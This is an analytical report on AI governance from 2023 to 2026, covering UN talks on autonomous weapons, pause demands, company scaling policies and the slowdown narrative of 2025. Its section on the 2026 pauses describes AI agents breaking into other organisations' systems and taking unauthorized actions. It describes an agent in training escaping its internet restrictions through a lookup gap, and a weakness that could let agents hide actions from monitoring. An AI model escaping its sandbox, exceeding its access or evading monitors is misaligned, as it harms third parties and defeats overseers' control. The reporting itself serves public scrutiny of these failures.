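In a statement quoted by Anews, the Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using the technology. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had sent a team to Geneva, said states had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". In another statement, he called the outcome an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus rule.

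The two sides largely agree on the facts. Nakamitsu compared the result with the previous mandate and with the collapse that had seemed possible on the first day, while the critics compared it with what most governments had wanted. Both had reasons for their choice. Nakamitsu's office depends on the convention's members continuing to use it, and campaigners need supporters to feel that the matter is urgent.

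The critics have the better case on what is likely to happen next. For the convention to produce a binding protocol, the experts would have to recommend one by consensus in 2028, and the members would then have to adopt it by consensus. Russia and the United States can each block it at either stage. Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" this year, so a protocol is possible only if one of the two governments, and probably both, change their position.

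### From concluding a treaty to starting talks

By November 2026 several news organisations were reporting that Guterres had wanted negotiations only to *begin* by the end of the year. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times said this but also mentioned his hopes for a binding deal that year. Khaama Press and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported only that he had hoped formal negotiations would begin in 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) kept to Nakamitsu's account that he had wanted a finished treaty.

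Like journalists, the UN's own disarmament office (UNODA) used the weaker version, and it did so on the day of the joint appeal. Under the headline of its *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), the two leaders ask states to launch negotiations "as soon as possible". In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that took note of Guterres's calls "to commence negotiations".

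Guterres also asked for less as the date approached. When he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they wrote that "this year must mark a turning point", but the text the ICRC published gives no date for finishing negotiations. In his video message to the conference, he asked states only to "move towards negotiating" an instrument. On 24 November, three days after the conference ended, he again called for states to launch negotiations urgently, and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no new deadline. He never set a deadline for starting talks, but reporters who combined his current request with his old date would have arrived at one.

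Campaigners also moved the date. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments that the Stop Killer Robots coalition issued in August, asked states to launch negotiations in 2026 and argued that one year would be enough to complete them. On that schedule, the treaty would be finished in late 2027, a year after the date the coalition had welcomed in 2023. The proposal that most governments backed in Geneva would have moved it to 2028. These changes were reasonable, because nobody could have negotiated a treaty in the few weeks that remained. But neither the renewed appeal nor the briefing acknowledges that the original date could no longer be met.

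States missed the weaker target as well, but the retelling made their failure look smaller. A reader who believes that Guterres wanted talks to start in 2026 may think that two years of work on an "instrument" comes close. His original demand was for negotiations to be finished by then, and governments have not started them.

### What the date achieved

The strongest case for the date's influence is the experts' timetable. In 2023, a few months after Guterres's paper, members gave the experts a target of the end of 2025. This was a year earlier than the review conference required and would have left 2026 free for the negotiations needed to meet his date. Guterres may well have encouraged members to choose that target.

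The experts did not keep to it. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that they agreed their text on 5 September 2026, at their final session before the review conference. They met the deadline set by the expiry of their mandate, and the conference was due in 2026 regardless of what Guterres said. His date may have made the plan more ambitious, but there is little sign that it sped up the work.

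Meeting the deadline also weakened the text. Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to water it down, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. РБК-Україна reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on changes, which removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The text was still useful to campaigners because every member had accepted it and, even before it was final, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

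According to Stop Killer Robots, the number of states supporting a treaty grew from 90 to 130 between July 2023 and August 2026. The date is only one possible cause. Armies began using weapons with more autonomy in those years, most visibly in Ukraine, and the campaign was already gaining support before Guterres named a year. The first General Assembly resolution built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in 2022.

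The date did make it harder to present the outcome as a plain success. Nakamitsu could not praise the agreement without conceding that the Secretary-General had asked for more, and most news reports compared the result with his goal, even when they described that goal wrongly. An undated appeal for new rules would not have given journalists that basis for comparison.

### Routes outside the convention

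Many campaigners now want to leave the convention. Løvold concludes that states that are serious about the problem will have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, complained that governments had merely put the problem off until 2028, according to Africanews. The Red Cross did not name a forum, but told states that they "must find a way" to act on the call by 163 countries. Stop Killer Robots had already written in August that the choice of forum matters less than starting, and that willing states should go ahead if others refuse.

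The General Assembly could convene treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty. Supporters appear to have enough votes, but the October resolution only calls for negotiations, and the Assembly would still have to settle a mandate, a place and a date. An interested government could also invite others to talks outside the UN, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. This would probably be the quickest route, but no government appears to have offered to host the talks.

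The third, less well-known way is in the convention itself. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of members agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, so supporters may have a majority by one country. But some of those members may not be ready to defy Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could again claim a veto at the end.

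All three ways could produce a treaty without Russia, the United States or Israel. Supporters argue that such a treaty would still put pressure on countries that stay out, as the landmine ban did. The pressure may be weaker for autonomous weapons because armies value them more as they learn to use them. They can also be hard to tell from remotely piloted weapons, since the difference may be in the software.

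Campaigners have threatened to abandon the convention before. After the 2021 review conference, a representative of Stop Killer Robots called it a dead end and said the discussion had to continue elsewhere, perhaps among willing states. The coalition helped bring the subject to the General Assembly, but in 2026 it was back in Geneva asking the convention's member states for a mandate. A treaty has more support now than in 2021, and there is a text to start from. But governments that would rather not break with Washington or Moscow have a new reason to wait, because the experts are not due to make their recommendation until 2028.

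## Demands that replace dates with conditions

When a date passes without the demand being met, campaigners can name another, as those in Geneva did, but people may then ask what happened to the last one. A conditional demand avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute has mostly made conditional demands since its six-month pause expired, and AI companies have made conditional promises. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026.

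Under some conditional demands, developers would stop until a condition is met, such as scientific agreement that a system is safe. Under others, they could continue until a system crosses a threshold, as in the leaders' call of September 2026. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because developers who must show that a system is safe would have to wait, while those who must stop only at a proven danger could continue.

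### Four texts without dates

The sentence that the heads of AI companies signed in May 2023 is the vaguest of the four. The signatories wrote that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They did not say who should do what, so a minister could claim to have met the request by attending a summit, and a campaigner could dispute that claim by comparing budgets. The organisers may not have minded, because they wanted to "open up discussion" and wrote in their preamble that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

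A year after the pause letter, Aguirre called its proposed measures "more urgent than ever" but did not set a new date. He wanted lawmakers to impose outside audits, liability for harm, cybersecurity standards and regulators with real powers. Anyone can look up whether a country has passed such laws, so this text is the easiest to judge. But he also wrote that "first we must make it safe", without saying what would prove it safe. The Institute still names no dates. In September 2026, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) called on every country to "immediately implement and enforce" licensing for AI systems and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

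The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". Governments would meet the demand by imposing the ban, and could lift it only when both conditions were met. The statement doesn't name anyone to decide whether they have been. Scientific consensus could mean a report from a UN panel or a survey of researchers, and public buy-in could mean a referendum in one country or polls in fifty countries. A few respected dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades, so companies may well see it as permanent. Supporters can reply that nobody should build the technology while experts disagree about whether it is safe.

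Conditions, like dates, can change when a demand is retold. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) began by describing a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". Under that wording, a government could let a company build superintelligence and forbid only its release.

The most recent of the four is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,224 employees of AI companies published in late July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it on his blog, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries would need to control the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that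 the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The US government could meet the request by helping to fund research on how countries might verify a slowdown.

The employees did not say when anyone should use these tools, and they disagree on this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the risk is or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objected that the letter's "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity.

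The vagueness attracted powerful supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The pause letter had responded to a similar phrase from OpenAI in 2023, and more than three years later the company had still not said how to recognise that point.

| Text | Request | What would count as met | Who would judge | Source |
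|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No test given | Nobody named | Center for AI Safety |
| One-year-later text, March 2024 | Impose audits, liability, standards and regulators by law | Legislatures pass the laws; no test of whether they are enough | Nobody named, but anyone can check the laws | Aguirre |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence | Governments impose the ban and keep it until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Future of Life Institute |
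| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI | The US government backs such an effort | Nobody named | Mowshowitz |

### Arguments for and against conditions

A good condition applies when the danger appears, even if forecasts of its timing were wrong. If every laboratory had accepted the six-month pause in 2023, it would have ended almost three years before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that developers must stop when their systems start breaking into other companies' computers would still have been in force that month. Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2045 can also support the same condition, because they can agree on what developers should do when such systems appear.

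Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument about the companies' own pauses. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards.

Campaigners who replace a date with a condition lose the chance to publicize a missed deadline. If the condition is scientific consensus about superintelligence, there is no set day for newspapers to report that it hasn't been met, and a minister who has done nothing for a year can say that the threshold is still far off.

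A condition also works only if tests can reliably detect when it has been met. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because the model was failing in new ways that its evaluations had missed. After its own models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment here means behaviour that the developers did not intend. A threshold based on these tests would not have stopped either company in time. Aguirre made a related objection in 2024, when he accused even careful companies of experimenting until the danger was evident and only then considering a pause. He compared this to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff edge.

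### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When AI companies make conditional promises, the party bound by the condition also decides whether it holds. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six months in the pause letter ran out. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures.

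Anthropic changed the conditions as its models improved. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing. The red-lines campaign cites a forecast of this capability as a reason for urgency. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, Anthropic also decided that that level's security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders. The company gave reasons for both changes, and they may be good ones, but it did not need any outsider's approval.

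The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. A rule to halt until the company could show that its models were safe would have required it to stop, but its actual policy allowed it to continue with stricter safeguards, which it says it adopted as a precaution.

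Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and wrote that the requirements at the policy's higher levels were very hard, and perhaps impossible, for one company to meet without collective action. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument is reasonable, but competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the pledge in September 2023. The company also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

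Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic would still delay development in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match a highly capable model, it would wait until it could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors could make such a case, it would delay until it matched their precautions. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless competitors, when a pause would be hardest to maintain and perhaps most needed.

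A conditional promise has no expiry date, but whoever made it can withdraw it as the condition gets close. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was entitled to revise it, but it wrote that it was making the change before its models reached the higher levels.

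### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI kept its threshold and acted on it. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

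OpenAI treated doubt as enough to trigger the rule, which avoided the ambiguity Anthropic had complained about. But OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for the model to be released.

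Governments can act as outside judges if they choose to. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July, US export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model after assessing its capabilities. These decisions concerned access to finished models, not training.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work that summer after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI described its first halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet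 curbs* details OpenAI's September halt.

| Company and time | What stopped | Stated trigger | Restart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | At first, research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools; later, two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack on Hugging Face; early evidence about Astra | Case by case, under stricter controls | OpenAI |
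| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | After new safety and security requirements | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks | Three incidents of unauthorised access, disclosed on 30 July | Most had resumed by 31 August | Anthropic |
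| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | On 20 September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions | 1 October, after fixes and further security tests | Business Standard; The Tribune |

OpenAI's September halt came less than a month after it restarted its largest run. During a search task, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI admitted its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August the company had told staff to pause such activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. If that rule applied here, OpenAI failed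 to act on its own much smaller condition for stopping.

### Comparison with the 2023 request

All of these halts were far shorter than the six months or more requested in the pause letter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the September halt, counted from the incident on 20 September. But OpenAI at first stopped only the affected run. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided on 25 September to pause the rest, which would make the full halt about six days long.

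Amodei asked for much more in September. In an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for "an extra year or two", two to four times the minimum in the pause letter. He gave a length but no calendar date, so nobody can say when the demand will expire. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

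The halts also covered less than the pause letter had asked for. Its signatories wanted all the key developers to stop together, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their own work at times they chose. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August pause. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic then showed that a company can do so for a few weeks, at least after a public failure, but neither accepted a long delay while its competitors kept working.

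The companies offered little more verification of their pauses than Altman had offered in 2023, when he told senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own after most of the work had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relied on the company's blog post. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A day earlier, two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified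 this.

The companies were stricter than the pause letter's central request in one way, because they tied the restart to specific repairs. Anthropic used its pause to build a system that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment, and OpenAI strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet.

There is no good evidence that the 2023 letter caused any of these pauses. Both companies attributed the pauses to their own incidents, and OpenAI also cited the evidence about Astra. The employees' letter is a more plausible influence on the later halts, since Anthropic mentioned it when explaining its changes in August. But OpenAI had stopped its first research runs immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, before the employees published anything. The incidents also helped the employees' letter gain support. *STATEMENT* (2026), from the Office of Congressman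 Josh Gottheimer, cited them as the reason the country needed mandatory rules and endorsed the employees' request.

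## The 2025 claim that AI was slowing down, and missed forecasts

Demands to restrain AI are easier to dismiss when people think it has stopped improving, as many did in August 2025. The claim that AI progress was levelling off spread within days of OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August, and White House officials soon declared that warnings of rapid progress had been mistaken. Measurements since then show that AI kept improving at about the earlier pace or faster. Despite the slowdown claim, California passed the first American law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI systems.

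### Expectations and the launch

OpenAI had itself raised expectations for GPT-5. Earlier in 2025 Sam Altman said, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5," according to EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025). Marcus's *GPT-5* reports that Altman posted a picture of the Death Star from a Star Wars film on the eve of the launch, and at the launch compared the model to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Many people had also been waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and Altman called the new model a significant step towards it.

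GPT-5's launch went badly for reasons that had little to do with its best model. The name covered several models, and software chose which one answered each question. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), explained that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, even within a single conversation. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning, and thousands of users signed a petition to get one of them back. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour.

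Journalists took the disappointment over GPT-5 as evidence about the whole field. In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Financial Times that the "underwhelming" model suggested progress was slowing. New Scientist drew the same conclusion from the model's "modest gains", and Futurism ran the headline *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*. An Edinburgh academic wrote more tentatively in The Conversation (2025) that GPT-5 might mark the end of ever more complicated models that nobody can understand.

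### The case made by Marcus and Newport

Gary Marcus had been predicting this for years. Shortly before GPT-5's release, he republished a December 2022 essay he had written about GPT-4, changing little except the model's name. He argued, more narrowly than the headlines, that making language models bigger would not by itself produce AGI, because the models fail on problems unlike those in their training data. He cited a study from Arizona State University that called their step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage", and examples of GPT-5 breaking the rules of chess and mislabelling pictures. His best evidence was that several rich companies had tried to build something far better than GPT-4 and had all ended up at a similar level, with similar faults. That suggests a limit in their shared method rather than one company's mistakes.

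Cal Newport, a computer scientist writing in the New Yorker, gave the fuller history. Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, began with a 2020 paper in which OpenAI researchers found that language models improve predictably as they grow. Their finding for size was roughly

error ∝ N^(−0.076),

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and the error measures how badly it predicts the next word. A model ten times larger therefore has an error about 16% lower. Newport likened this to a hockey stick, but the formula gives the opposite shape, since each further 16% costs ten times as much. What excited people was that these modest gains in prediction had come with striking new abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

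According to Newport, the abilities then stopped appearing on schedule. By autumn 2024 OpenAI had found that its next large model, code-named Orion, beat its predecessors by much less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 specialised chips but gained no great lead over its competitors. Companies turned to post-training, which refines an already trained model for tasks such as mathematics or programming. Newport compared this to tuning a car when nobody knows how to replace it with a faster one. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), he said that progress after GPT-4 "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

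Neither man concluded that governments could relax. Newport wanted them to use the "reprieve" to write good regulations. Marcus told the forecaster Peter Wildeford that he could accept a range of 8 to 15 years for AGI, which is still soon. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, one customer saw the botched launch as a reason for stronger regulation because it showed that OpenAI could not be trusted.

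### What White House officials made of it

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew a different lesson. His post on X on 9 August began, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported on the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted it in full. Sacks wrote that the "doomers" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he wrote, the leading models were clustering around similar scores and overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself".

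Sacks praised "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" and did not say that progress had stopped. He also acknowledged that the situation could change. His observation about competition has held up fairly well. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on 7 September 2026, and a newer Anthropic model led by the end of the month.

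But his inference was weak. A take-off of the kind he described would need AI systems that can do most AI research themselves, and few of the people he was criticising had expected such systems by August 2025. Someone who expected a take-off in 2028 and someone who expected none would both have predicted close competition that summer, so it was little reason to prefer either view.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further, posting that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, thought this reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But he replied that one product launch could not rule out AGI over any period that matters for policy.

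By November, Sacks had shifted from criticizing the forecasts to criticizing the people who made them. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires, an accusation that did not depend on how GPT-5 had performed.

### Replies at the time

The day after the launch, the policy newsletter Transformer published *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, had called the release "surprisingly incremental" but now thought he had been too hasty. Earlier leaps had come from huge increases in computing power. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on GPT-5, said that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each used about 100 times more computation in the first stage of training, and that GPT-5 did not. Altman said that OpenAI had aimed for a useful and affordable product instead, so on this account the launch did not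 test scaling.

Marcus answered that if OpenAI had chosen not to build a much larger model, that was more evidence that larger models no longer paid off. Mowshowitz partly conceded this, writing that size alone had "lost steam" relative to its cost, though he added that earlier models had already made that clear. The two sides were closer than they sounded. There were good arguments both for Marcus's view that companies could not reach AGI by size alone and for his critics' view that companies had found other ways to improve their models. A government can use only the second point to estimate how much time it has.

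Garrison Lovely criticised the comparison behind the headlines in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Reviewers had compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only weeks or months old, but remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. New Scientist's reporter had pointed him to two tests on which the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On one of them, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 67-point gain on that test because only 33 points were left. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their predecessors on the tests that mattered at the time of each release, and found dramatic improvements in both cases.

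Lovely also found that the Financial Times had shortened a quotation from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The newspaper quoted him as saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on "abstract ideas like AGI", but left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. It added the sentence after Brundage complained.

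All three writers worried about how policymakers in Washington would react. A week after the launch, Hashim predicted in Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* that policymakers would now see preparing for advanced AI as less urgent, and that people like Sacks would have "a false sense of security". Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, said people who barely used AI were asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure.

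Lovely suggested that one consequence was Trump's decision, soon after Sacks's post, to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. But Transformer's first article, published the day before the post, already mentioned a licence backlog delaying H20 shipments to China, so the government must have changed its policy earlier. Mowshowitz wrote in an August essay titled *GPT-5* that the administration had been pursuing market share for American chips for months, and that the disappointing launch was only "the latest talking point".

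### Measurements before and after

METR, the evaluator that later examined OpenAI's internal systems, measures progress by the length of tasks AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In August 2025 it estimated this time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called the model "somewhat above-trend".

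Lovely used METR's figures to compare generations. GPT-3's horizon was nine seconds and GPT-4's was five minutes, a 33-fold increase. GPT-5's was about 27 times longer than GPT-4's, which Lovely conceded "suggests a relative slowdown". But progress was slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the smaller increase came in less time. A 33-fold increase in 34 months is about 5.1 doublings, or one every 6.7 months. A 27-fold increase in 29 months is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 6.1 months.

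The later record is less ambiguous. The horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates. The other column shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale.

| Model | Date | METR's time horizon | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
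| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The longest horizon more than tripled in the six months after GPT-5. Epoch's index rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch gives the trend since 2024 as 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the edition, and found that the index rose about half as fast before April 2024. The index's growth therefore did not slow before or after the launch of GPT-5, which had supposedly revealed a slowdown.

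Both measures have weaknesses. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so its horizons cannot show whether progress changed pace after the spring of 2026. Epoch's index has no natural unit, and a point near the top may not represent the same improvement as a point near the bottom.

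A more serious objection is that a model can do well on tests and still be of limited use. In the week after GPT-5's launch, METR itself published a study showing that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. Marcus cited the study in *OpenAI's Waterloo?* as evidence for his view. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI system with a 12-hour horizon can replace a 12-hour shift. But it would support a slowdown only if the gap between tests and real work had been growing, which the study could not show because it looked only at models from early 2025.

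Marcus and his fellow sceptic Ed Zitron also made a forecast that could be checked without a benchmark. When Newport asked them how large the generative AI market would be in the coming years, Zitron said $50 billion and Marcus said fifty, "maybe a hundred". By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters, and The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. These figures are unaudited, scale up a short period to a year, and don't measure profit. Even so, the two companies' combined annualised revenue seems to have passed Marcus's upper figure within a year of his forecast.

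### Laws passed during the narrative

California enacted SB 53, a bill on advanced AI, despite the narrative that AI was slowing down. The bill was the clearest test of whether that narrative had changed politics as much as its critics feared, since a change that large should have stalled such bills in the autumn of 2025. Lobbyists were already working against SB 53, and Transformer reported in mid-August that the Consumer Technology Association had urged Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose it. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, 53 days after GPT-5's release. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

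Exactly a year earlier, before anyone was talking about GPT-5's failure, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 asked less of companies and followed the advice of experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. These differences are a better explanation for his signing it than the slowdown narrative, although comparing only the two outcomes would suggest that the narrative helped regulation. The experts reported in June 2025, so the main ideas in the law were older than the narrative. Legislators did drop a requirement for outside audits in the final weeks. Worries about AI may have faded enough to make that easier, but industry lobbying explains it at least as well. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI suggested that companies following European rules should count as complying with California's, an argument that doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving.

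The evidence from New York is more mixed. The state's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 was released, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's and relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Hochul decided after months of claims that AI was slowing down, but also after months of lobbying and while the White House was threatening states that regulated AI.

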